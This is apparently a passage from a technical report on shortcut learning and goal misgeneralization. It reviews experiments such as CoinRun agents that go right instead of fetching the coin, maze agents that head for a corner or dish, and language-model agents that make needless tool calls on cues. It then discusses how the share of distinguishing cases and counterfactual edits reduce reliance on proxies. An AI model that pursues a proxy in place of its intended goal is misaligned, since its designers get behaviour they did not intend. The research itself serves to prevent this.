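Researchers can sometimes edit one feature of every image in a set of photographs, even though photographs don't come from a generator with a setting for each feature. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, did this to test classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. An animal's shape and the texture of its skin or fur nearly always go together in photographs. To find out which one the classifiers used, the researchers made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin.

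When an answer matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the shape 96% of the time for people and 22% of the time for ResNet-50, a standard network.

The researchers then built a new training set by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from about 79,000, keeping the original label. This mostly preserved the overall shapes but made the texture unrelated to the label. The same kind of network, trained from scratch on these images, chose shape 81% of the time. The test images came from a different restyling method, so the network had not simply adapted to one program's output.

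Geirhos and colleagues also checked that the edit had removed the shortcut. They trained a network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show an object's overall shape. Its top five guesses included the correct label for 70% of ordinary photographs but only 10% of repainted ones. Designers can use the same check elsewhere by training a model that has access only to the proxy. If the model still does well, the proxy still predicts the label.

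Removing texture lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs, because texture is real evidence about what an object is. The network trained only on repainted images got 60% of ordinary photographs right, compared with 76% for the standard network. Training on both kinds of image raised accuracy to 75%, and further training on ordinary photographs raised it to 77%. The networks trained on both kinds were also better at locating objects in pictures. Whether texture counts as a proxy depends on what the designer wants the classifier to detect. A designer who only wants accurate labels for ordinary photographs has less reason to remove it.

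### Shortcuts that come from merging data

Designers often combine existing datasets instead of generating new data. This can create a correlation that neither dataset had alone, even though it seems like an easy way to add variety.

*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) studied Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million recorded robot episodes from many separate projects, each with its own cameras, rooms and tasks. In a simulated scene, the researchers instructed three robot-control models trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently picked up a can of Coke instead, a task that occurred in only one of the source datasets. The models seem to have used the look of the scene to identify the dataset, and the dataset to identify the task.

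A short calculation shows how merging produces the shortcut. Let $u$ be something that matters for the task, such as which object to pick up, and $v$ something that doesn't, such as the camera's viewpoint. Suppose $u$ and $v$ are independent within each of two equally large datasets, but the datasets share no objects and no viewpoints. In the merged data, the viewpoint reveals which dataset an episode came from, and so rules out half the objects. That is one bit of information. Xing and colleagues divide it by the average entropy of $u$ and $v$, a measure of how varied they are, to get

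$$\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{4}{C + 4},$$

where $C$ adds up the entropies of $u$ and $v$ within the two datasets, in bits. With one object and one viewpoint in each dataset, $C$ is 0 and the correlation is perfect, at 1. With four equally common objects and four viewpoints in each, every entropy is 2 bits, so $C$ is 8 and the value falls to one third.

More variety within each dataset therefore makes the shortcut less useful, but the viewpoint still provides one bit of information. The datasets have to share objects or viewpoints to remove that bit. In the researchers' simulations, more variety within the datasets and smaller differences between them each generally reduced the models' reliance on the shortcut.

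Adding variety can also make generalization worse. In one simulated test, the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint, so the viewpoint alone identified the task. One model's success on new combinations of task and viewpoint dropped to zero.

They also tried a repair on a real robot arm. A pretrained model learned one task from camera A and another from camera B, and tended to do the task that went with the camera, whatever the instruction was. When each task was paired with the other camera, the model succeeded only 20% of the time. Adding demonstrations of a third task, filmed from both cameras, raised success to 75% and eliminated the wrong-task behavior. Using software to create artificial views from the other camera also helped, raising success to 55%.

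With the third task added, each camera went with two tasks, so the model now did better by following the instruction. The original missing combinations were still missing, and camera and task were still not independent. If all four combinations in the new data were equally common, the camera carried half a bit of information about the task, down from one bit. The result is encouraging for designers who can't include every combination, but it comes from one small experiment with one model.

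Xing and colleagues recommend fixing the features that are hard to vary and systematically varying the rest. This makes sense for camera viewpoint, because a viewpoint that never changes can't help a model tell one task from another. It is bad advice for any feature the agent could adopt as a goal. CoinRun's designers always placed the coin at the right end of the level, and agents learned to go right rather than to get the coin.

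Medical imaging has the same problem with merged data. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on chest X-rays from four sources, which they treat as four hospitals. For each of nine labels, such as pneumonia, they compared a model trained on one hospital's images with a model trained on images from that hospital and a second hospital. They tested both models on new images from both hospitals and measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of hospital and diagnosis where the model was least accurate.

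Adding the second hospital lowered this figure in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), even though that hospital was also in the test. This probably happened because the models used the hospital to guess the diagnosis, as the pneumonia detector described earlier did. Pneumonia appeared in 6.8% of one hospital's images and 1.3% of another's. Recognizing the hospital is also easy, since a network could separate two of the hospitals from the other two almost perfectly using an 8-by-8-pixel square from the centre of the image.

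In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose for patients whose diagnosis could be guessed correctly from their hospital and fell for the others, as expected if the model was using the shortcut. However, the models were weak to begin with, with a median worst-group accuracy of only 16% for pneumonia, so these results are better evidence of how merging can go wrong than of how a good diagnostic system would behave.

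The obvious remedy is to make hospital and diagnosis independent. Compton and colleagues did this by discarding images, mostly of healthy patients, until the disease was equally common in both hospitals. In the 47 cases where adding the second hospital had hurt worst-group accuracy, balancing improved it in 45, but the balanced model beat the one trained on a single hospital in only 33. Where adding the second hospital had helped, balancing lowered accuracy in 26 of 61 cases. Much of this harm probably came from having fewer images, since balancing lowered accuracy in only 16% of comparisons when the researchers kept the amount of data constant. A generator can produce the missing combinations instead of discarding data.

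### Generated environments for language-model agents

Language models that act as agents now often train in simulated software, such as an online shop with tools for searching and ordering. Running an untrained agent on real systems is dangerous, and building simulations by hand is slow, so researchers generate them automatically. The *RandomWorld* system, described in *Procedural Environment Generation for Tool-Use Agents* (2025), produces a practically unlimited supply of tools and tasks.

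*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this field, defines diversity as "broad and non-redundant coverage" of tasks, states, tools and wording. Developers typically pursue it by filtering out environments that resemble existing ones, or by tracking which kinds of tool and task they have covered. Li and colleagues think there are well-established methods for checking that environments work, but call the study of diversity preliminary.

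The usual measures compare environments with one another. *Agent World Model* (2026) converts the descriptions of 1,000 environments into lists of numbers and finds that new environments keep adding variety as the collection grows. *The World Won't Stay Still* (2026) compares the tools in 200 simulated shops using the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the ratio of tools two shops share to tools found in either. The average distance is 0.976, about what two shops with 20 tools each would score if they shared one tool.

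None of these measures depends on the reward. Suppose the agent in all 200 shops was rewarded for buying the item the customer described, and that item was always first in the search results. The shops would still have a Jaccard distance of 0.976, but an agent could learn to buy whatever came first. This kind of diversity is like the variety of obstacles in CoinRun, which made agents more skilful without changing what they pursued.

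The controlled experiments so far fit this comparison. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a language model agent in one of four text environments and tested it in the other three. Adding small amounts of irrelevant text to what the agent read in training consistently improved its success in the other environments. Training on a box-pushing puzzle prepared agents for a simulated science laboratory better than training in a more realistic household simulator did. However, the researchers measured skill in new environments and did not test agents in situations where an intended goal and its proxy conflicted.

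*AgentRobustBench* comes closer because its varied training includes misleading descriptions that push the agent towards the wrong tool. An agent might rely on a description instead of working out which tool it needs. However, the perturbations are meant to keep agents working under messy conditions, not to find out what they have learned to pursue.

Yang and colleagues tested a cue against the real need for a tool in their experiment with irrelevant markers on factual questions. They then changed the reward to use a second language model's judgments of whether each tool call was necessary, which largely stopped the needless calls without hurting performance. The corresponding change to the environment would be to put the marker on factual questions and mathematics problems equally often.

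There seems to be no controlled test showing that the diversity of generated environments, as developers measure it, separates a goal from a proxy. Such a test would need to compare agents trained on two sets of environments with equal diversity scores. A chosen cue would always accompany the reward in the first set and vary independently of it in the second. If only agents trained on the first set followed the cue when it no longer matched the goal, the cue's independence from the reward would explain the difference, since the diversity scores were equal.

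## How many distinguishing cases are enough

A generator that draws every feature independently produces plenty of levels in which the proxy and the target diverge. Designers who build levels by hand, film real robots or collect photographs may have only a few such cases, so they need to know how many are enough. In the main experiments with agents, the share needed ranged from about 1% to about 10% of levels. The differences between these experiments suggest what makes a small share sufficient, which is more useful than any single figure.

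### Moving the coin and the cheese

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on sets of levels that differed in how often the coin appeared at a random place instead of the right-hand end. They counted how often each agent missed a randomly placed coin and went on to the end of the level, and separately how often it died or got stuck. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the rate of missed coins, and larger shares reduced it further. In their usual training set of 100,000 levels, 2% is about 2,000 levels.

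The researchers also worked out how often an agent would touch an invisible coin by accident. Even the agents trained with the coin always at the end did somewhat better than this baseline, so they had not ignored the coin completely.

The same team's maze experiments were less encouraging. They let the cheese appear anywhere within a region in the upper right corner, and trained agents with regions of size 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but agents still used location as a proxy unless the region was quite large.

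This looks odd next to the CoinRun result, because even a small region puts the cheese outside the exact corner in most levels. If the region is four squares on a side and every square is open, the cheese is outside the corner in 15 levels out of 16. But a mouse that heads for the corner loses very little reward, because it still ends up within a few steps of the cheese. The CoinRun levels with random coins were much rarer, but an agent that missed the coin in one of them lost the whole reward.

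The replication in *Goal Misgeneralization*, where coins in the rightmost fifth of the level were enough, varied the range of coin positions, not the share of unusual levels. The researchers placed coins at intervals of 10% of the level's length, so a coin in the rightmost fifth was equally likely to be at 80%, 90% or 100%, and about two-thirds of the training levels had the coin short of the end. The 2% in the original series isn't comparable, because the replication changed the coin's position only slightly but did so in a very large share of levels. The replication's result seems solid, since it averages ten training runs with 1,000 test episodes each. Unlike in the original, the agent trained only with coins at the end earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible.

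Both CoinRun experiments have a limitation that the maze does not. The agent starts at the left, so nearly every coin is to its right. An agent that still had the goal of going right, but had learned to pick up coins on the way, would do well in these tests. In the maze, the cheese can be in the opposite direction from the corner, so the mouse has to choose between them.

### Thresholds in three mazes

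In 2025, Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured the effect of the share of distinguishing levels more systematically. They built three games on a 13-by-13 grid and trained agents by domain randomization, drawing a fixed share of levels from a generator that produced mostly distinguishing levels. They tested shares from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison.

| Game | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
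|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish on the same square | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

When distinguishing levels made up a smaller share of training, the agents did badly in them but still did well in ordinary levels. In the distinguishing levels they still reached the corner, reached the dish or collected surplus keys, so they had kept their skills and were pursuing the proxy. The largest share tested below 100% was 10%, so the higher thresholds are known only roughly.

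Each agent in the corner game trained on about 1.5 million mazes over 200 million steps, with a fresh batch of 256 mazes in every round. A 1% share would have included some 15,000 distinguishing mazes, many more than the 2,000 random-coin levels in CoinRun, and the agents still went for the corner. The two experiments are closer in the number of steps spent on distinguishing levels. The CoinRun agents averaged about 2,000 steps per level, so they spent roughly 4 million steps in random-coin levels, compared with about 2 million in distinguishing mazes in the corner game.

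Abdel Sadek and colleagues say the CoinRun result shows that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels prevents goal misgeneralization. This overstates the original finding, which was that 2% helped a lot and more random coins helped further. Once this is corrected, the two papers conflict less. Both found that a few percent of distinguishing levels can help a great deal, and the newer one also shows that 1% can be nearly useless.

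### What it costs to keep a proxy

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that distinguishing cases can be too rare to change what an agent learns. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and scale the reward so that every return lies between 0 and 1. Training never finds exactly the best policy, so suppose it stops at one whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. If $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$, training could stop at a policy that follows the proxy perfectly.

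The policy constructed in the proof does what is best for the proxy in every level. In non-distinguishing levels this is also best for the target, by definition, so the policy loses nothing. In distinguishing levels its return is at least 0 and the best possible return is at most 1, so it loses at most 1. Its average loss over training is therefore at most $\alpha$, which is within the tolerance $\varepsilon$. If a share $\beta$ of the levels in deployment are $C$-distinguishing, meaning that following the proxy can lower the return by more than $C$, the same policy falls short of the best return by more than $\beta C$ on average.

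The proof allows for the worst case, where following the proxy forfeits the entire reward. If it costs $L$ per distinguishing level instead, the average loss is $\alpha L$, and by the same reasoning a learner can keep the proxy whenever $\alpha L \leq \varepsilon$. To rule out a policy that follows the proxy everywhere, the designer needs

$$\alpha > \frac{\varepsilon}{L}.$$

Suppose training stops within 0.02 of the best return, and an agent that follows the proxy loses 0.5 in each distinguishing level. With distinguishing levels making up 3% of training, following the proxy costs 0.015 on average, which is too little to matter. The share has to exceed 4%. Other values give these minimum shares:

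| Loss per distinguishing level ($L$) | Training stops within 0.02 | Training stops within 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 5% |
| 0.03 | 67% | 17% |

The bottom row shows a case a designer might face when a proxy only delays the reward. In these maze experiments, each step of delay shrank a reward by 0.1%, so a 30-step detour to fetch a useless key reduces the next reward by about 3%. A learner that stops within 0.02 of the best return could keep making such detours even if they reduced its reward in two-thirds of its training levels.

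Yet distinguishing cases in about 10% of levels were enough in the game of keys and chests. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which shows only that a learner can end up with the proxy. Whether it does depends on its inductive bias, which the theorem leaves out. Some learners would choose the target without any distinguishing levels. The detours in that game may also have reduced the reward by more than 3%, because each episode ended after 128 steps.

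Exceeding the minimum share rules out complete reliance on the proxy, but an agent that follows the proxy in only a fraction $f$ of the distinguishing levels loses only $\alpha L f$. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $L = 0.5$, a share of 8% still allows an agent to follow the proxy in half the distinguishing levels. Reducing that fraction to less than a tenth would require a share of more than 40%.

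Real agents do fail in this partial way. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one agent from each training condition in a single maze, moving the cheese through 122 positions. Agents trained with a larger share of distinguishing levels generally reached the cheese in more positions, but there were still positions where an agent failed. An average score over random levels can hide these blind spots.

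### What moves the threshold

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ depends partly on how long training lasts. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended training in the dish game from 200 million steps to as many as 1.5 billion. When 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, domain randomization gradually stopped producing agents that went for the dish. With smaller shares, the extra training brought less and less improvement, and even 1.5 billion steps did not match what most adversarial methods achieved in 200 million. A tenfold cut in the share can therefore require several times as much training, and below some share, training longer is not a practical substitute for more distinguishing levels.

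The threshold also depends on how prominent the proxy is. An agent in these games sees the maze as a stack of grids, each marking where one kind of thing is. In the main experiments, one grid marked the cheese and six identical grids marked the dish, which made the dish easier for the network to pick up. When only one grid marked the dish, agents trained by domain randomization were fairly reliable even with very few distinguishing levels. Adding copies of the dish grid made them much more likely to go for the dish. Because nothing else about the game changed, this shows that agents need more distinguishing cases to overcome a more prominent proxy, which fits what Lovering and colleagues found in classifiers.

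Distinguishing levels also have to differ enough from the ordinary ones. In another variant of the corner game, the distinguishing levels put the cheese only within a limited region around the corner. Domain randomization did badly at every region size the researchers tried, which agrees with the results of the earlier maze series.

The way an episode ends can affect how much a mouse loses by following the proxy. In the dish game, touching the dish ends the episode, so a mouse that goes for the dish first never gets the cheese. In the corner game, a mouse that has reached the corner can still find the cheese if it has time. This might partly explain why 1% was enough in the dish game even with six copies of the dish, though the games differ in other ways too.

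Some distinguishing situations arise only late in an episode, so counting levels can be misleading. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes a game in which an agent earns points for apples and loses points when monsters catch it. It can also pick up shields, which destroy monsters but earn nothing. One group of agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present and shields were almost always useful. In 200-step episodes, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the period without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes. A designer could therefore correct the reliance on this proxy by running the same levels for longer.

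### Exceptions in photographs

Classifiers have a similar problem when only a few training images break the correlation. Two common test cases are Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the kind of bird, and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs where the usual task is to tell whether the person is blond. Only 6% of the photographs labelled blond show men, so a classifier that relies partly on gender can miss many blond men with little effect on its overall accuracy.

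Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy on these datasets, where one group might be land birds over water. Suppose 5% of the test pictures show a bird on the wrong background, and a classifier gets 70% of these right and 97% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is almost 96%, even though it gets 30% of the birds on the wrong background wrong.

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, compared several ways of making better use of the exceptions. Ordinary training, which minimizes the average error, gave a worst-group accuracy of 68.8% on Waterbirds. Group DRO, a method from Sagawa and colleagues that minimizes the error of whichever group is doing worst, raised this to 90.6% with the same photographs. Reweighting, as in earlier work by Idrissi and colleagues, makes each case from a small group or class count for more.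 It also did better than ordinary training, provided that training stopped early enough.

These methods give the distinguishing cases more influence without adding more of them. Weighting four groups equally raises the theorem's $\alpha$ to one half, since two of the four are exceptions. But the designer has to know which group each training picture belongs to, and so must already have identified the shortcut.

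Izmailov and colleagues then asked whether, during ordinary training, the network had failed to learn what birds look like or had learned it but failed to use it. They used a procedure from Kirichenko and colleagues that retrains only the network's last layer, which combines the extracted features into an answer. They removed this layer, ran a held-out set of pictures with equal numbers from every group through the rest of the network, and fitted a new last layer to the resulting features. To make the result more stable, they did this ten times with different balanced selections and averaged the weights.

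After the last layer was retrained, the ordinarily trained network reached 91.1% and the one trained with group DRO reached 90%. On all six datasets tested, including satellite images, chest X-rays and text, the special training methods were then at most one or two points better than ordinary training. So the ordinary network had extracted the bird's features well enough, but its last layer had given too much weight to the background.

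A small number of exceptions may therefore be enough for a classifier to learn the target feature but too few to make it rely on that feature. Training on a small balanced set can then make it do so. With a stronger pretrained network, the same procedure reached 97% on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA. Part of this success may come from pretraining on a large collection of photographs, an advantage that an agent trained from scratch does not have.

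Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, studied how models learn without pretraining. Each artificial case was a list of numbers, all $+1$ or $-1$. The target was the product of one fixed set of entries, and the shortcut was the product of another, usually smaller set. Products of more entries are harder to learn, so the researchers could set the difficulty of the target and the shortcut by choosing the size of each set. They could also set the share of cases in which the two agreed.

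A small network's learning time for the target hardly changed as the shortcut and the target agreed in a larger share of cases, until that share passed a threshold and learning suddenly took longer. Simpler shortcuts tended to cause longer delays, though even a shortcut almost as complicated as the target slowed learning. The network eventually learned the target perfectly even when the two features agreed in 99% of cases, but it had an unlimited supply of new cases. When the supply was limited, slower learning of the target was associated with worse final performance.

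### Memorizing the exceptions

The number of distinguishing cases matters because a large network can fit its training set perfectly without learning the rule the designer wants. Suppose a training set has 950 pictures of birds on the expected background and 50 exceptions. A network could classify the 950 by background and memorize the 50 exceptions. It would then get every training picture right but misclassify every new exception.

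Reweighting doesn't solve this. The designer can give each of the 50 exceptions 19 times the weight, so that together they count as much as the 950 other pictures. This has a strong effect early in training but, as in gradient starvation, the network learns very little from a picture it already labels confidently. If it has memorized an exception and gives the correct label a probability of 0.999, the error is 0.001, and the extra weight raises that only to 0.019. Little in the training set then pushes the network to recognize the birds instead of remembering the exceptions.

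Izmailov and colleagues report that reweighted networks got worse during training on several datasets, so they stopped training early. Memorization would produce this pattern, but so could other kinds of overfitting.

A generator that supplies new levels throughout training prevents this kind of memorization, because the agent rarely sees the same level twice. With a fixed set of levels, the designer needs to count the distinct distinguishing levels as well as their share. If 2% of 5,000 levels are distinguishing, the agent has only 100 from which to learn that the coin matters, and Cobbe and colleagues' agents largely memorized a training set of 100 CoinRun levels. Showing the distinguishing levels more often would raise $\alpha$, but it would also give the agent more chances to memorize them.

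### Choosing the share and the timing

When distinguishing levels take no extra work to make, the designer has little reason to look for the smallest share that works. Varying the proxy independently of the target throughout training makes a large share of the levels distinguishing in most environments. Making every level distinguishing can do harm, though. Agents trained only on levels with ten keys and three chests did worse when keys were scarce and chests plentiful, which they had never seen. And if the cheese is never in the corner, the corner again helps predict where the cheese is, so the agent can learn to avoid the corner.

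When distinguishing levels are hard to produce, the designer can estimate the minimum share from $\varepsilon / L$. The invisible-coin test measures $L$, the return an agent loses by ignoring the coin. If a good agent earns 9.5 of the 10 points in levels with random coins, and an agent that can't see the coin earns 4, ignoring the coin loses 5.5 points, or 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is the gap between a trained agent's average return and the best possible return. In a small maze, a program can calculate the best return from the shortest path to the cheese. In more complicated environments, the designer may have to use the best result of any training run instead, which will make $\varepsilon$ look smaller than it is. It would be sensible to aim for several times the minimum, because an agent trained with a share just above it can still follow the proxy in most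 distinguishing levels.

Raising $L$ may be easier than adding levels. An agent that runs right loses more reward if the coin is far from the end of the level than if it is nearby, and also if the episode ends when the agent reaches the wall. A shorter time limit turns a harmless detour into a lost reward, but a limit that is too short might prevent the agent from reaching situations that distinguish the goals, as the 25-step episodes did.

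These estimates are rough enough that a trial series is worth running. The designer could train several agents at each of four shares of distinguishing levels (1%, 3%, 10% and 30%) and test them all only in distinguishing levels. If performance is still rising between 10% and 30%, 10% is not enough. The series should use the same network, observations and length of training as the final agent, since changing any of these might change the share needed.

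The evidence on when to introduce distinguishing cases is less direct. Brown and Young's maze agents kept valuing the features of their first goal after those features had stopped earning reward, which is a reason to include distinguishing cases from the beginning. Qiu and colleagues similarly found that separate groups of units in their networks learned the shortcut and the target, and that the shortcut units remained even after the network had fully learned the target. When the correlation was strong, the last layer's weights on the shortcut also changed little. An agent that first encounters a distinguishing level late in training would probably have to overcome a well-established proxy.

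Retraining the last layer shows that a late correction can still work, at least for classifiers that have learned the target feature. Qiu and colleagues traced its success mainly to smaller weights on the units for the shortcut, so the shortcut stays in the network but has less influence on the answer. None of this work compares giving an agent the same distinguishing cases early and late. Until someone does, it seems safer to include them as a constant share of the training data from the start and hold back a balanced set for a correction at the end.

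The percentages transfer poorly. They come from small networks trained from scratch in simple games with one known proxy and a correct reward. Even within a single game, changing how many grids marked the dish changed how many distinguishing levels the agents needed. A large language model differs in its size, its pretraining and the number of proxies in its data, and each difference could raise or lower the threshold. The relation between the share of distinguishing levels, the reward lost by following the proxy and the precision of training should transfer better, because it follows from averaging the reward over levels and doesn't depend on the kind of network. A designer can use it to decide which shares to try in a new environment, but will have to run the series again to find out which of them works.

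## Building counterfactual pairs

Designers who have too few cases that separate the intended concept from its proxies can make more by editing existing ones. Each original and its edited version form a counterfactual pair. The method is most useful for text, photographs and recorded experience, where no generator can sample each feature independently.

### Two kinds of edit

An editor can build a counterfactual pair by changing the intended concept in an example and flipping the label, or by changing a proxy and keeping the label. Suppose a classifier should detect whether a film review is favourable, and the words "horror" and "script" both appear mostly in negative reviews.

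| Review | Label | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| The script of this horror film is dull | Negative | Nothing (original) |
| The script of this horror film is gripping | Positive | The opinion |
| The script of this romance is dull | Negative | The genre |

When an editor changes only the opinion in a review, everything else appears once with each label, so "horror", "script", and any cues nobody noticed don't predict the label within that pair. Changing only the genre gives the classifier evidence that genre doesn't matter, but "script" still appears only with the negative label. Editing proxies addresses only the ones the editor changes, but the editor doesn't have to know everything that makes a review negative, as long as the edit leaves all of it in place.

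The same two edits work in a maze. Suppose the cheese always lies on a dish in the top right corner, and the mouse earns reward only for reaching the cheese. The designer copies a level and moves only the cheese to the left-hand side, so neither the dish nor the corner leads to the reward in the copy. The walls and starting point are the same in both levels, so the mouse can't use them to tell where the cheese is either. If the designer instead moves only the dish, a mouse that heads for the dish misses the reward, but one that heads for the corner still finds the cheese. Nobody has to relabel the copies by hand, because the reward depends only on reaching the cheese, wherever it is.

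*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Causal Logit Perturbation* (2025) applies both kinds of edit to photographs. It removes either only the object, which changes the label, or only the background, which does not.

Label-flipping edits remove a correlation completely only if every case gets a partner. Suppose a shortcut agrees with one of two labels in a share $p$ of the original cases, and the editor adds flipped partners for a randomly chosen share $f$ of them. The shortcut then agrees with the label in a share

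$$\frac{p + f(1-p)}{1+f}$$

of the combined data. With $p = 0.9$, a full set of partners brings this down to 0.5, which makes the shortcut useless. Partners for a tenth of the cases only bring it down to 0.83.

### Paying people to rewrite reviews

In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) tested label-flipping edits on text. They paid online workers to rewrite about 2,400 film reviews so that the opposite label applied, the text stayed coherent and nothing changed unnecessarily. One worker changed a rating from 3 stars out of 10 to 8. Others added sarcasm, or wrote that something was "supposed to be" fantastic. Workers spent about five minutes on each revision and earned 65 cents for it.

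The researchers then trained several classifiers. These are the results, in percent correct, for a linear classifier that weighs individual words and for the language model BERT:

| Training reviews | Linear, original tests | Linear, revised tests | BERT, original tests | BERT, revised tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
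| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |

After training on original reviews, the linear classifier did little better than chance on revised ones. It had given large weights to words such as "horror" and "script". Training only on revised reviews reversed these associations, because most reviews containing "horror" were now positive. In the combined set, these words appeared equally often with both labels, since the editors had not changed them. Training on the combined set lowered accuracy on original reviews by one or two points, compared with training on the same number of originals.

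A classifier trained on revised reviews has an advantage when tested on revised reviews, so the results on other kinds of text are more convincing. Kaushik and colleagues tested five types of classifier on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets. Classifiers trained on the combined set were more accurate than those trained on the same number of original reviews in 14 of the 15 comparisons. For example, BERT's accuracy on Amazon reviews rose from 80.0% to 85.1%.

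Another experiment added the 1,700 revised reviews to 19,000 originals, so fewer than a tenth of the originals had a revised version. The linear classifier's accuracy on revised reviews rose from 60.9% to 76.2%, but it had reached 87.3% with far less data when every original was paired. BERT reached 93.9%, nearly as high as with full pairing, so a pretrained model may need fewer pairs.

The second task was language inference, in which a classifier decides whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. In SNLI, a large collection of such pairs, the correct label can often be predicted from the hypothesis alone. A classifier that was not given the premise was right 69% of the time, about twice the rate of always guessing the most common label.

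Workers rewrote one sentence of each pair while keeping the other fixed, once for each of the two labels that didn't originally apply. Every original pair therefore gained four revised versions, two with a new premise and two with a new hypothesis. Three of the resulting five pairs have the same hypothesis but different labels, so the hypothesis alone can't determine the answer. BERT scored as follows:

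| Training pairs | Original tests | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 original | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 8,300 mixed original and revised | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 500,000 original | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

When tested on revised premises, BERT scored higher after training on a mix of 8,300 original and edited pairs than after training on 500,000 original pairs. This is good evidence that the edits weakened the model's reliance on the hypothesis, because a classifier that uses that shortcut should do worst on this test. However, training on the larger set gave better results on original pairs and revised hypotheses. A designer who has 500,000 original pairs would therefore do better to add edited pairs than to replace the originals with them.

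A follow-up paper, *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020), uses a linear model to explain why the edits help. If the learner measures the target perfectly, and the target alone determines the label, the learner gives a correlated shortcut no weight. If it measures the target with some error, the shortcut carries extra information about the target's true value and gets some weight. Real networks probably measure concepts such as sentiment imprecisely, which would help explain why they rely on shortcuts. Editing the target independently of the shortcut removes the extra information that the shortcut carried.

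They also tested whether people can identify the words that carry the target. Replacing the words people had marked as evidence of sentiment with random ones lowered a linear classifier's accuracy by about 11% on film reviews and 29% on Yelp. Replacing the other words lowered it by about 10% on film reviews but raised it slightly on Yelp. The other words had helped mainly within the original collection, as one would expect of shortcuts.

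### When edits change only part of the target

Later experiments with edited text were less encouraging. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) review studies in which edited examples generalized no better than ordinary ones, or helped only if they were much cheaper to make. They argue that this happens because editors usually change only some of the features that determine the label.

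In one example, the premise describes a lady whose two children are eating a pizza. An editor can make the hypothesis "the two children near the lady are eating something" false by changing "eating" to "drinking". If every edit changes the verb, a model can learn to compare only the verbs. It will then miss the contradiction when someone changes "two" to "three", even though ordinary training data might have taught it to check numbers.

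Joshi and He make this precise with a linear model. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The target features $x_r$ average $y\mu_r$, the shortcut features $x_s$ average $y\mu_s$, and both vary randomly around these averages. Fitting a linear predictor by least squares gives the weights

$$\hat{w} = \mathrm{Cov}(x,x)^{-1}\mu, \qquad \mu = (\mu_r, \mu_s).$$

The predictor gives weight to both groups, because nothing in the training data distinguishes them.

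A complete edit flips the label and shifts the target features by $-2y\mu_r$, to where they would typically be under the other label. It leaves the shortcut alone. The shortcut features then average $y\mu_s$ in the original half of the data and $-y\mu_s$ in the edited half, where $y$ is now the label each case carries. These cancel, so the shortcut is uncorrelated with the label and the fitted weights become

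$$\hat{w}_c = (\Sigma_r^{-1}\mu_r,\; 0),$$

where $\Sigma_r$ is the covariance matrix of the target features. This is exactly the predictor the designer wants, and the editor never had to identify the shortcut.

Suppose the target features fall into two groups, such as verbs and numbers, and editors change only the verbs. The numbers, like the shortcut, stay the same when the label flips, so their correlation with the label also cancels. The predictor then gives no weight to either the shortcut or the numbers, even though it should use the numbers.

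Whether this is worse than no editing depends on how much of the target the edits cover. Assume that the random variation has unit variance and that $\mu_r$ and $\mu_s$ both have length 1, and let $q$ be the squared length of the edited part of $\mu_r$, which is its share of the target's signal. Measure error as the mean squared difference from the ideal predictor's output on data where the shortcut is unrelated to the label. Solving the model gives

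$$\text{error without edits} = \frac{1}{6}, \qquad \text{error with partial edits} = \frac{1-q}{2(1+q)}.$$

With a quarter of the signal edited, the error is 0.30, nearly twice the error without edits. With three quarters edited, it falls to about 0.07. The errors with and without edits are equal at $q = 0.5$. Joshi and He give a higher break-even point, about 0.77, under the same assumptions, but the equations don't seem to support it. With either value, narrow edits can result in a larger error than no edits.

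To look for this effect in practice, Joshi and He sorted Kaushik and colleagues' language-inference edits by type. They trained the language model RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 edits of a single type, or on 1,400 unedited pairs. Each figure below is the average of five training runs:

| Training data | Insertion tests | Word-replacement tests | Negation tests | Deletion tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
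| Unedited pairs | 74.9% | 75.2% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
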